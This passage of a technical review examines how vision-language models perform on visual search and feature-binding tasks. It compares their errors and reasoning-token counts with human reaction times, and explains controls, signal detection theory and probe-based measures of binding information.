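| Yellow circles, blue squares and textured yellow squares | Colour, shape and material together | 40–50% overall in large displays |

The colour searches provide a control that Campbell and colleagues' experiment lacked. The models made very few errors when the target had a unique colour, even with two kinds of distractor, so a mixture of distractors isn't enough to cause the errors in conjunction search. The models also failed at the material search, where targets differed from every distractor in a single feature, so failure doesn't require a conjunction.

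Zhang and colleagues ranked the 18 flat and 3D conditions by difficulty and compared the rankings. The models' errors correlated with people's errors at 0.82 and with people's response times at 0.91. Response times are a useful comparison because people could take longer over difficult displays instead of making more mistakes. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that human response times predict where vision-language models fail on other visual tasks.

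These rank correlations are high, but they could be high even if people and models agreed only roughly. If both agreed on which nine conditions were easier and which nine were harder, but their rankings within each half were unrelated, the expected correlation would still be 0.75. A correlation of 0.82 is therefore good evidence that people and models find broadly the same searches hard, but weak evidence that they search in the same way.

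### Where people and models differ

Zhang and colleagues found that people made fewer errors on target-absent trials but generally took longer on them, except in the easiest searches. The models had to answer immediately, and on difficult displays they often favoured one answer. In the simpler conjunction search, with yellow circles and blue squares, the models missed at most 9 percent of the targets at 256 items but wrongly reported a target on more than half of the target-absent trials. They also favoured "present" when the display included blue circles.

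The opposite happened in the 3D search for a combination of colour, shape and material, where the models missed up to 79 percent of the targets but were almost always right when there was no target. A model that missed 79 percent would have an overall error rate of about 40 percent, which could look like random guessing if researchers reported only the average. Izadi and colleagues used the harmonic mean because of the same problem.

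A system that worked from a list of features would tend to answer "present" in the first two conjunction searches, because yellow and square are on the list whether or not the target is there. It should also do so in the third search, but there the models tended to answer "absent". One possible reason is the prompt, which specified that the target had no texture. If the models tended to answer "absent" whenever they detected texture, this would also explain why they missed so many targets in the material search. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bias arises when the model chooses an answer, partly because the models' errors were spread fairly evenly across the display, whereas people were better at finding targets near the centre.

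Adding blue circles to the yellow circles and blue squares made the search easier for people, but the models made more errors. People probably found it easier because they looked only at the yellow items. In a display of 128 items with a target, replacing some of the other distractors with blue circles reduced the number of yellow items from 65 to 43, so someone who ignored everything blue would have about a third fewer items to check.

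The three models evidently did not benefit from this strategy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' single pass through the image, which does not let them select the yellow items and then look again at their shapes. That may be right, but a transformer has many layers and could in principle select by colour in one layer and compare shapes in a later one. The result therefore does not show that the models' design rules out the strategy.

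Adding an unknown number of blue circles also removes the counting shortcut. Without them, the number of yellow items plus the number of squares exceeds the total number of items only if the target is present, so a system that could estimate these numbers might sometimes detect the target in a small display without binding. A model that relied on totals would also do worse with the extra distractors, so it would be useful to test for this directly. The shortcut can't explain much at 256 items, where the target changes the sum by less than half a percent.

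Burden and colleagues' digit task gave a similar result, with colour helping people but not models. The two studies used different models and different questions, so it is less likely that either result was due only to how the study was designed. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only small models from one company and did not allow reasoning, so the difference may not apply to stronger systems. Wick found in 2026 that GPT-4o was at chance in conjunction search with 32 items, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both 98 percent correct.

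## Reasoning length as a stand-in for reaction time

When a model gets 98 percent of conjunction searches right, its accuracy reveals little about how it searches. Researchers have tried two main substitutes for the reaction times they would measure in people. Wick measures how much text a model writes before it answers, while others use human response times to predict where models make mistakes.

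### Why a single pass has no reaction time

A transformer makes one pass through its layers for each piece of text it produces. The number of layers is fixed, and an image of a given size usually becomes the same number of spatial tokens whether it shows 4 letters or 32. The network therefore does about as much computation for an easy display as for a hard one. Processing time can still vary, but MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that it depends more on the hardware than on how much computation the model does.

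In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate an upper limit on how many simple operations, such as adding two numbers, a network can do one after another in a single pass. For Gemma 3 27B, one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, the limit is 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> *T*, where *T* is the length of the sequence in tokens. Doubling the length raises the limit by only 20 operations, and the limit at the model's maximum length is 11,662.

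A model can get past this limit by writing, because each piece of text it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes small transformers trained on problems in which each step depends on the one before. They solved problems of every length tested when they wrote out the steps, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased what they had written.

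Developers train *reasoning models* to write this kind of intermediate text before they answer. The text is made up of *reasoning tokens*, each a word or part of a word. The number of tokens can vary with a problem's difficulty, unlike the amount of computation in a single pass.

### Searching for a red T

In the main experiment by Wick, the target was a red T. The distractors were black T's in the feature search, and red L's and black T's in the conjunction search. Displays had 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters. For each set size and type of search, there were 25 displays with the target and 25 without, for a total of 400. The models had to answer "yes" or "no".

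Every model was perfect in the feature search. The table shows the results for the conjunction search, with a dash for models that did no reasoning.

| Model | Correct with 32 letters | Extra tokens per letter, target present | Correlation with human response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | – | – |
| o4-mini | 54% | No reliable increase | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 90% | – | – |
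| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning on | 98% | 2.8 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 0.9 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 5.0 | 0.73 |

Nearly all the errors were missed targets, so GPT-4o scored 50 percent on the largest displays by missing almost every target, not by guessing at random. A score of 98 percent is 49 out of 50, so the true accuracy could be about 90 percent. Sonnet gave only four more correct answers with reasoning switched on, which could easily be due to chance.

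In the feature search, no model wrote more than about half a token extra for each added letter. GPT-5.5 wrote five extra tokens per letter in the conjunction search, which can't come only from a habit of writing more about crowded images, because the feature displays were just as crowded. However, the feature displays had only one kind of distractor, so a search for a unique colour among mixed distractors, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, would have been a better control.

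The correlations in the last column are between average token counts and average human reaction times from the 2010 data set, across 16 combinations of search type, set size and target presence. The people had searched for coloured bars rather than letters, in displays of at most 18 items. Half of the 16 combinations were feature searches, which were easy for both people and models, so part of the correlation may show only that both found conjunction search harder.

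### Present and absent targets

In the 2010 conjunction search, people's target-absent slope was about 2.8 times their target-present slope. For GPT-5.5, the target-present slope was steeper. Wick suggests that the models may write more to confirm a target they have found, or stop early when they answer "no". Zhang and colleagues compare this reversal with their own models' tendency to favour one answer on difficult displays, and suggest that the pattern holds across different kinds of model.

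But the human order returned when Wick removed colour and asked the models to find a black T among black L's:

| GPT-5.5's search | Extra tokens per letter, target present | Extra tokens per letter, target absent | Absent ÷ present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red T among red L's and black T's | 5.0 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Black T among black L's | 3.8 | 12.5 | 3.3 |

The reversal is therefore not a general feature of how GPT-5.5 searches. The two rows are also hard to explain as a simple serial search. If the model checked letters one at a time and used colour to skip the black ones, removing colour should roughly double both slopes. Instead, the target-absent slope more than quadrupled, while the target-present slope didn't rise at all.

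The text of the reasoning might explain this, but OpenAI's *Reasoning models* documentation says that outside users can see only the number of reasoning tokens. On target-absent trials, GPT-5.5 used about 80 reasoning tokens for 4 letters and 422 for 32. That would be enough to list every letter, but outside researchers can't check whether it did.

### Blurring, counting and tilted bars

GPT-5.5 might have written more about large conjunction displays because it had trouble telling small T's from L's. To test this, Wick shrank the images with 16 and 32 letters and enlarged them again, which blurred the strokes but kept the colours and layout. GPT-5.5 and Opus still found the targets, even when the letters were smears a few pixels across. With 32 letters, GPT-5.5 wrote more at the blurriest level than at intermediate levels, but it wrote at least as much about the original sharp letters as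 about slightly blurred ones. This is good evidence that poor resolution was not the main reason GPT-5.5 wrote more about large displays. Opus wrote too little to show a pattern.

In the counting task, the two models reported how many T's were among the L's. Opus was exactly right on 96.7 percent of 300 displays and GPT-5.5 on 99.3 percent. No display had more than four T's, so the results don't show whether the models can count larger numbers of targets. Both models wrote more as the number of T's or L's increased, and GPT-5.5 wrote over a thousand tokens for the most crowded displays, about ten times as many as Opus. Wick expected people to undercount on this task, because finding one target often makes them miss others, but didn't test any people on it.

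The last task tested search asymmetry with tilted and vertical bars. People find a tilted bar among vertical ones more easily than the reverse, but the models had the most difficulty confirming that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted bar. GPT-5.5 made no errors on target-absent trials, but it wrote a median of 241 tokens when all the bars were vertical and only 69 when all were tilted. Opus again wrote very little, and it was right on 51 of 100 all-vertical displays and 96 of 100 all-tilted ones.

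Wick notes that the wording may have contributed, since one prompt asked about a "tilted" bar and the other about a "vertical" one. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.5 wrote more as bars were added, even though one feature was enough to identify the target. A rising token count therefore does not by itself show that a model is binding features, just as a steep search slope does not by itself show that a person is.

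### Predicting a model's errors from human times

In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues treat human response time, rather than token counts, as a measure of how much step-by-step processing a task needs. They test whether it predicts models' errors on three kinds of task, using four models that include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

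In the geometry task, people and models picked the one figure out of six that broke a rule the other five followed, such as having two parallel lines. Across 37 rules, the longer people took, the less accurate the models were, with a correlation of −0.73. In the mental rotation task, people and models judged whether two rotated letters were the same or mirror images, and the correlation across rotation angles up to 90 degrees was −0.88. In the third task, models counted up to eight shapes and did worse in the conditions where people were slower.

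Budny and colleagues conclude that the models can't process images step by step as people do. The correlations alone are weak support for this, because human *accuracy* on the geometry task predicted model accuracy about as well (0.75) as human response time did. Both correlations could arise if some rules are harder to see. A long response time also doesn't prove that people are processing serially.

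The stronger evidence comes from letting models work in steps. The table shows the percentage correct for people, the original models answering directly, and three reasoning models.

| Task | People | Direct answers | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting separate shapes, all different colours | 98.5 | 91.3 | 99.7 |
| Counting separate shapes, all one colour | 98.7 | 85.0 | 95.6 |
| Counting overlapping shapes, all different colours | 71.8 | 61.7 | 72.1 |
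| Counting overlapping shapes, all one colour | 69.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mental rotation | 79.6 | 56.7 | 58.1 |

Budny and colleagues argue that written reasoning helps when a model can name each object, for example by its colour, and helps much less when it can't. The results mostly fit this. The reasoning models were different from the non-reasoning ones and generally newer, so better vision may explain some of the gains, but it should also have helped with overlapping shapes of one colour.

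Reasoning models also did poorly on a set of difficult rotations, answering 48 percent correctly. OpenAI's o3 reached 89 percent when it could use software to crop and rotate the images, compared with 75 percent for people. So steps carried out on the image can help where written steps don't, although a tool that rotates images does much of this task for the model.

Budny and colleagues did not test visual search, where Zhang and colleagues found a similar link between human reaction times and model errors. Their account implies that written reasoning should help little in a display of many identical L's, since a model can't give each one its own description. Yet GPT-5.5 and Opus were nearly perfect at finding a T among as many as 31 L's. The models may have referred to the letters by position, or may not have needed to name them at all.

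### What a token count measures

The best support for using token counts as a stand-in for reaction time comes from reasoning problems rather than visual search. In a 2025 study described by MIT News, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. The models generated more tokens on problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the correlations between human time and token count for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, as 0.57 on average within each kind of problem and 0.97 between kinds.

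Hu and Wang found that the match can be quite detailed. Having to carry reliably slowed people down on sums written in digits, but not on sums written in words. The larger of the two models they tested, GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same difference in its token counts. This is hard to explain if a model just writes more when a problem looks longer.

Other evidence suggests that the relationship depends on training. Hu and Wang describe earlier work on smaller models trained to imitate a reasoning model's text. These models still wrote at length, but the correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. In their own tests, Hu and Wang found that changing a model's effort setting barely changed the correlation. They concluded that a model learns during training how to distribute its tokens across problems, although the setting had also barely changed the number of tokens.

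Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, give the clearest example of a token count that does not follow difficulty. They trained a small transformer to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm, so they knew how many steps each maze required. The length of its output matched difficulty fairly well for mazes like those in its training, but the relationship disappeared for some other types of maze. On grids with no walls, it found a valid path in only 5 of 100 cases and sometimes kept writing until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens.

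This model learned by copying worked solutions, whereas developers of reasoning models usually also reward correct answers, so the result may not apply to GPT-5.5. It is still a reason for caution with visual search, because displays of scattered T's and L's are probably unlike most of the problems these models trained on. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) also found no general match between token counts and human response times in tasks with made-up words.

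If a single model uses more reasoning tokens as set size grows, that is reasonable evidence that it treats larger displays as harder. Comparing the slope of this increase between models is much less informative, because models differ in training and writing style.

A flat count is harder to interpret. Opus wrote three or four tokens when looking for a T among L's, hardly more than the one-word answer. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides whether to reason before answering and how much. Opus may have compared all the letters in parallel, but it could also have done some serial work inside its layers without writing anything. Using the limit for Gemma 3 27B as a rough guide, a single pass has room for at most about 360 sequential operations for each of 32 letters. This upper limit doesn't show that a trained network would use its layers this way.

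A low count doesn't show that a task is easy for the model either, since Opus also wrote very little about the vertical bars but got half of the target-absent displays wrong. Wick proposes giving every model the same fixed amount of reasoning. Testing models with no reasoning at all is becoming harder because, according to OpenAI's documentation, newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra reject requests to switch it off.

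When a model's internal values are public, researchers can measure how many layers it needs before its answer settles. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, read out a provisional answer at each layer of 20 models, including two vision transformers that recognised objects. Adding measures of how the answer changed from layer to layer predicted human behaviour, including response times, better than the final answer alone. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between the layer at which a vision model solved a problem and the time people took, but the correlation fell to 0.16 after controlling for the model's confidence.

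The closest evidence in visual search comes from Burden and colleagues' probes of Llama 3.2 90B, which needed deeper layers for conjunction search than for feature search. If the depth also increased with set size, that would suggest that search takes extra processing that a token count doesn't measure.

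## What a pass or a failure proves about binding

Accuracy, token counts and processing depth measure how hard a display is for a model, but they don't show that the model needed binding to answer. In the standard conjunction search, a system can answer correctly every time without recording which colour goes with which shape, while one that binds every item correctly can still make many errors.

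### How to pass without binding

The counting shortcut that would reveal a green T among green H's and brown T's also works on the flat displays that Campbell and colleagues used. When a display has only red L's and green T's, the number of L's equals the number of red letters. Adding the target, a green L, makes the L's outnumber the red letters by one.

A network could use this shortcut without counting letters one by one. If each letter adds a colour signal and a shape signal to a single embedding of the whole image, that embedding contains the totals, and a simple classifier can subtract one from the other.

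A real system would probably only estimate the totals. Suppose half the letters are red, each estimate has a typical error of 5 percent, and the system answers "present" if it estimates at least half a letter more L's than red letters. Its accuracy would be:

| Letters in the display | Accuracy without any binding |
|---|---|
| 4 | over 99% |
| 8 | 96% |
| 16 | 81% |
| 32 | 67% |
| 64 | 59% |

In a feature search for a green circle among red ones, the same system would stay accurate at every set size, because it would only have to detect whether a green item was present. So the usual sign of a binding problem, accuracy that stays flat in feature search but declines with set size in conjunction search, could come from a system that never binds anything.

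### Displays with matched totals

To defeat the shortcut, an experimenter can add red T's and match the totals:

| | Red L | Red T | Green T | Green L | All red | All green | All L | All T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target absent | 12 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Target present | 11 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 20 |

The target-present and target-absent displays differ only in that one red L and one green T have swapped colours. If the letters consist of the same two bars, the total area of each colour stays the same too. Without the other red T's, the target-present display would contain a lone red T, and a model could answer "yes" whenever it detected any unusual letter. The task shouldn't be especially hard for people, who can ignore the 20 red letters and check the 12 green ones.

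A model that relied only on totals would have to give both displays in a pair the same answer. It would be right on one of them, so its accuracy would be 50 percent, but it would never get a whole pair right. Random guessing would also give 50 percent accuracy, but it would get both displays right in 25 percent of pairs. Scoring by pairs therefore separates a model that guesses from one that relies on totals.

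Even when the totals match across the whole image, they can differ within parts of it. If the two letters that exchange colours are far apart, a system could find the target by comparing the number of L's with the number of red letters in each quarter of the display. Burden and colleagues asked which quarter holds the target. With standard distractors, that task would make counting easier because each quarter has fewer items. Exchanging colours between neighbouring letters keeps the totals matched in any region that contains both letters.

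*The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, describes a test set on the same principle, with pairs of images that have the same features but bind them differently. Making two images differ as little as possible doesn't guarantee that they have the same features. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) describes a task in which a model names the colour of the one shape with a black outline, and the paired images differ only in the feature that determines the answer. If that shape changes from red to blue, the image has one fewer red object and one more blue one. Moving the outline from a red shape to a blue one would change the answer without changing the number of objects of each colour.

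Testing with matched pairs of images can change the results greatly. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) trained small classifiers to identify a target from one embedding of the whole image. The target was a circle or triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 distractors. With 10 to 19 distractors, the classifiers were right on 62 to 66 percent of ordinary images, where guessing would give 17 percent. The researchers also paired each image with one in which the target had exchanged its colour, its shape or both with other objects. The classifiers got both images right in 3.2 to 3.5 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 2.8 percent.

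Each ordinary image contained the target, one to three extra objects of its shape, and one to three objects of the other possible target shape. The target's shape was therefore usually the more common of the two, and exact counts of the two shapes alone would identify it 78 percent of the time. When the number of extra objects with the target's shape rose from one to three, one classifier's accuracy rose by 28 percentage points. Michalkiewicz and colleagues say this is consistent with "counting scene-level features", and the results on matched pairs strongly support that explanation.

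The vision network still had the information despite the failure on matched pairs. A probe that could concentrate on a few of the network's spatial tokens got 93.5 percent of the pairs right.

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 search displays of 50 letters to answer in a single pass. It was nearly perfect on new displays with one target, even when the target was a combination it had never searched for in training, so it had not just learned to detect a few combinations. But it did not generalise to displays with several targets, which should be easier. They concluded that it had exploited statistical regularities in the training displays, though they did not identify which ones. It may have used feature totals, but a model that answered "present" to any surplus would have done well with ten targets. If it did use totals, it must have learned a narrower rule, such as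 answering "present" only when the surplus was exactly one.

### How to fail for other reasons

A rise in errors with set size isn't specific to binding. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether a given colour was present in scenes of one to five flat shapes, a question that requires no binding. Errors rose from 6 percent with one shape to 42 percent with five, though this is an older and fairly weak model.

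Michalkiewicz and colleagues found something similar when they made every object black. The classifiers had to say whether the target was a circle or a triangle, so there was no colour to bind. Those given a single embedding got 54 to 59 percent of pairs right, compared with 94 percent for the probe that could select spatial tokens. A single embedding of a crowded scene can fail to preserve information about a small object, whether or not the task requires binding.

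Small items are a related problem. Zhang and colleagues drew squares 49 pixels wide in images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. If a network shrank these images to 224 by 224 and cut them into 196 patches, the squares would be about 6 pixels wide, and the largest displays would have more items than patches. Many models take larger images, but outside researchers often can't check how a commercial model resizes them. If two items fall in one patch and the model mixes up their colours, that is a real binding error, but larger items might prevent it. Blurring the image, as Wick did, is one way to test whether resolution matters.

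The wording of the prompt can also change the score. Chodavarapu gave models the same multiple-choice questions with two prompts. On questions about an object's colour, the second prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 56 to 73 percent. It also raised the model's accuracy from 34 to 50 percent when a plain grey image replaced the picture, so seeing the picture added 22 points under the first prompt and 23 under the second. The second prompt seems to have helped the model choose plausible answers rather than see the colours better.

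*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) reports a larger effect of wording. Two Claude models, each with reasoning on or off, gave the illusory answer 0.4 to 13 percent of the time when asked about the physical fact. When asked how the picture looked, they gave it 71 to 89 percent of the time, even after being told the true answer. An experimenter who asks what a model "sees" could therefore record an error that the model wouldn't make if asked what is there.

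The type of error is also a clue to its cause. If a model's only fault is that two letters sometimes exchange colours, it should report false targets but miss no real ones. Suppose the target is a green L among red L's and green T's. When the target is absent, an exchange between a red L and a green T creates a false green L. When the target is present, exchanging its colour with a red L's still leaves one green L, and exchanging it with a green T's changes nothing. The target would disappear only if it lost its green without another L gaining it.

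In Wick's experiment, nearly all of GPT-4o's errors were missed targets, which exchanges of colour between objects can't explain. But a model with a strong bias towards answering "absent" could also exchange colours without reporting the false targets this creates.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

*Signal detection theory* is a standard way to separate how well someone can detect a target from how willing they are to say "present". It assumes that each display produces internal evidence, which varies along a bell curve and is higher on average when the target is present. The observer answers "present" if the evidence exceeds a cutoff. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the difference between the average evidence with and without a target, in standard deviations. The cutoff's distance from the midpoint between these averages measures the observer's bias toward either answer.

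Both measures come from the *hit rate*, the share of targets the observer reports, and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of target-absent displays on which the observer says "present". Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion *p* of the area below it. Then:

- *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- bias = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

With 91 percent hits and 50 percent false alarms, *z*(0.91) is about 1.34 and *z*(0.50) is 0, so sensitivity is 1.34 and the bias is −0.67, a strong tendency to answer "present". These rates are close to the averages in Zhang and colleagues' simpler conjunction search with 256 items. The next table compares them with an unbiased observer of the same sensitivity, and with the 3D search in which the models missed up to 79 percent of targets. The false-alarm rate for the 3D search is an assumed 1 percent, because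 Zhang and colleagues describe performance without a target only as near-perfect.

| Case | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler conjunction search | 91% | 50% | 70.5% | 1.34 | −0.67 |
| Same sensitivity, no bias | 75% | 25% | 75% | 1.34 | 0 |
| 3D search for colour, shape and material | 21% | 1% | 60% | 1.52 | +1.57 |

Accuracy is about 10 points lower in the 3D search than in the simpler one, but sensitivity is about the same. Most of the difference in accuracy could therefore come from the models' cutoff for choosing an answer, rather than from how well they could tell the displays apart.

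A score of 50 percent doesn't prove that a model has no information either. An observer with a sensitivity of 1 and a very strict cutoff, three standard deviations above the target-absent average, would report only 2 percent of targets and almost never give a false alarm. In an experiment with 25 displays of each kind, this observer would usually score 50 or 52 percent. If a model's developer provides the probability of each answer, researchers can see whether "yes" becomes more likely when the target is present, even if the model always answers "no".

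Averaging over several models can also mislead. If one model is always right and another always answers "present", their average hit rate is 100 percent and their average false-alarm rate is 50 percent. Those averages suggest a single observer with good sensitivity and a strong bias, which describes neither model. Sensitivity also can't be used to tell why the evidence is weak, because a system that estimates feature totals could have the same *d′* as one that binds features but sometimes misreads a letter.

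### Difficulty that any observer would share

Zhang and colleagues found that people and models had trouble with broadly the same searches. This could mean people and models share a mechanism, or only that some displays contain less usable information. Vision scientists separate these possibilities with an *ideal observer*, a calculation of the best performance possible with the information available. *Ideal Observer Theory* (Kersten and Mamassian, 2007) explains that the first step is to model the information for a task without assuming anything about the observer under study.

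Geisler applied this approach to the early stages of vision, up to the light-sensitive cells of the eye. He found that differences in the information in the stimuli, and processes before the nervous system, could explain many effects that researchers had attributed to neural mechanisms. The same could be true of visual search. If crowding many similar items together makes a target hard for any limited observer to detect, a correlation between the performance of people and models is weak evidence that they bind features in the same way.

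An ideal observer with access to every pixel would make no errors on a clean computer-generated display, even with 256 items. An ideal-observer calculation can explain why some displays are harder only if it includes some loss of information, such as coarse patches or noise in the signal from each item. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* describes how this kind of analysis separates the limits of a visual representation from inefficiency in the decisions that follow.

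A very small chance of misjudging each item can make large displays hard. Suppose an observer binds every item correctly but mistakes 1 distractor in 370 for the target, perhaps by misreading its shape. With 256 distractors, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (369/370)<sup>256</sup>, or about 50 percent. This is roughly the models' false-alarm rate in the simpler conjunction search, so that rate could occur without any binding errors.

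The simple observer should make fewer false alarms when the search includes added blue circles. The target was a yellow square, and blue circles share neither of its features, so we can assume the observer never mistakes a blue circle for the target. In a target-absent display of 256 items, about a third would be blue circles, leaving 171 that could cause a false alarm. The predicted false-alarm rate falls from 50 to 37 percent. People did find this search easier, but the models made more errors.

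This reversal is more informative than the overall correlation. The human result fits an observer who looks only at yellow items, but also one who checks every item and never mistakes a blue circle for the target. The models' result fits neither, so their difficulty can't come only from the number of items that resemble the target. It could still come from a bias, since the models tended to answer "present" when there were blue circles. A stronger test for a shared mechanism would calculate how difficult each display should be for a limited ideal observer, then check whether people and models still agree on the differences in difficulty that the calculation doesn't explain.

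### Controls for a binding error

Before calling an error a binding error, researchers need evidence on several points:

1. The model can identify each object when it appears alone at the same size. In Michalkiewicz and colleagues' colour task, the classifiers did this almost perfectly. In the task with black shapes, however, one classifier was at chance with the target alone, although it did better than chance in crowded displays. It had trained only on crowded displays, so an unfamiliar layout can make even an easy control fail.

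2. The model can answer questions about colour alone and shape alone in equally crowded displays, with the same spacing and mixture of distractors. A colour question isn't enough if the conjunction search also requires telling a T from an L.

3. Displays with and without a target have the same feature totals, and scores count complete pairs. Adding a third kind of distractor in fixed proportions doesn't guarantee this. With 128 items, Zhang and colleagues' displays with blue circles had 44 squares if there was a target and, by their rule for filling the display, 43 if there wasn't. Huang and colleagues deal with the same problem in their measure of binding information by subtracting what the features alone explain.

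4. Hits and false alarms appear separately for each model, with enough trials to estimate both.

5. The result holds under several wordings and doesn't depend on which item is the target. Burden and colleagues tested both a 2 among 5's and a 5 among 2's for this reason.

6. The model can't do well without the image. In a set of 500 questions about how parts relate to wholes, Chodavarapu found that six models scored 66 to 95 percent with a grey image, where guessing would give 33 percent.

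7. Wrong answers combine features from different objects in the display more often than chance would predict. Chodavarapu's colour questions allow this comparison, because one wrong answer is the colour of another object in the picture and the other is an unrelated colour.

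## Measuring binding information inside a vision model

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model failed to record which features go together or recorded this but failed to use it. When a model's internal values are public, researchers can look for these pairings in its embeddings. Huang and colleagues measured how much information an embedding contains about which objects are in a picture, and found far less in a vision transformer's summary token than in its spatial tokens. Other researchers have found that a single embedding can hold the feature pairings for two objects even when the model's output doesn't reflect them.

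### Binding information in bits

In this measure, *F* is the feature code (which features are present), *O* is the object code (which types of object are present), and *Z* is the representation under test, such as the summary token or the full set of spatial tokens.

Uncertainty, written *H*, is also measured in bits. With *n* equally likely possibilities, it is log<sub>2</sub> *n*. *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the objects before anyone examines *Z*, and *H*(*O*|*Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Binding information is the difference between them:

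*I*(*O*;*Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O*|*Z*)

Suppose a picture shows either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. The entropy *H*(*O*) is then 1 bit. An embedding that reliably differs between the two pictures contains the whole bit. A list of features contains none of it, because the list is the same for both pictures.

In more varied scenes, however, a feature list does give some information about which objects are present. Suppose all 16 possible sets of red and blue squares and circles are equally likely, so that *H*(*O*) is 4 bits. Nine of the sets have a feature code of their own, and the other seven all have the code 1111. Knowing the feature code leaves no uncertainty about the first nine and log<sub>2</sub> 7 = 2.81 bits about the rest, or 1.23 bits on average. The list therefore provides 2.77 bits of binding information, even though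 it does not record which features belong to the same object.

Huang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting what the representation reveals about the features alone:

binding information beyond features = *I*(*O*;*Z*) − *I*(*F*;*Z*)

For the feature list, this is 2.77 − 2.77 = 0. A complete record of the objects would score 4 − 2.77 = 1.23 bits.

### Why a probe's loss sets a bound

Nobody can calculate *H*(*O*|*Z*) directly for an embedding of hundreds of numbers, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with probes. A probe takes the embedding and assigns a probability to each possible object code. Its *loss* on a picture is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it assigned to the correct code, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits.

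A probe's average loss can't be lower than *H*(*O*|*Z*), the uncertainty that remains once the embedding is known. Suppose an embedding is identical for the two pictures above. A probe that gives each picture a probability of 50 percent loses 1 bit every time. A probe that always gives the first picture 90 percent loses 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.32 when it is wrong, or 1.74 on average. The average loss equals *H*(*O*|*Z*) plus a nonnegative penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. Subtracting the loss from *H*(*O*) therefore gives a minimum for the binding information, which a better probe might raise.

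The estimate of binding information beyond features can be too high, because it is the difference between two estimates that may both be too low. If the probe for features is poor, too little is subtracted.

With 64 types of object, there are far too many possible codes for one probe to list, so Huang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type and added up the losses. Each probe also received the correct answers for the types before it, which let it use regularities such as the fixed number of objects per image. Without those answers, the total loss for one family of probes rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

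### The summary token and the spatial tokens

The main test used eight colours and eight shapes. Each image had 18 different objects in random places, drawn from six of the colours and six of the shapes. The test images used 131 selections of colours and shapes, so *H*(*F*) was log<sub>2</sub> 131 = 7.0 bits. Each selection allowed about 8.06 billion sets of 18 objects, so *H*(*O*) was 39.9 bits. A perfect feature list would leave 32.9 of those bits unresolved.

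Huang and colleagues applied their probes to DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. The best probe of its summary token was a small deep network, which left 20.6 of the 39.9 bits of uncertainty unresolved. It therefore recovered 19.4 bits, or 48.5 percent of the total (subtracting the rounded figures gives 19.3).

| Probe | Bits left | Bits recovered | Share of all binding information | Share beyond features |
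|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, summary token | 34.2 | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic, summary token | 22.0 | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep network, summary token | 20.6 | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Attention, spatial tokens | 3.1 | 36.8 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A *linear* probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. A *quadratic* probe multiplies the numbers in pairs and computes a weighted sum of the products. To see why this can help, suppose an embedding has two numbers. One picture produces (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where the objects are, and the other produces (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No weighted sum of the two numbers separates the pictures, but their product is always 1 for the first picture and −1 for the second.

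The 0.8 percent figure for linear probes depends on which probe is used to estimate the feature information that is subtracted. Huang and colleagues subtracted the 5.4 bits that a quadratic probe could read. A linear probe could read only 2.6 bits, and subtracting those instead would give 3.1 bits beyond features, or about 9 percent. Both percentages are low, and the linear probe left 34.2 bits of uncertainty, more than would remain for an observer who knew every colour and shape in the picture but not how they were paired.

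Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe that used one set of weights for all red objects, another for all squares, and so on. It had a sixth as many parameters, but its loss rose by only 2.4 bits. This suggests that much of the information about a red square comes from the product of a "red" part and a "square" part, both of which the network reuses for other objects. The tensor product representation binds features in a similar way.

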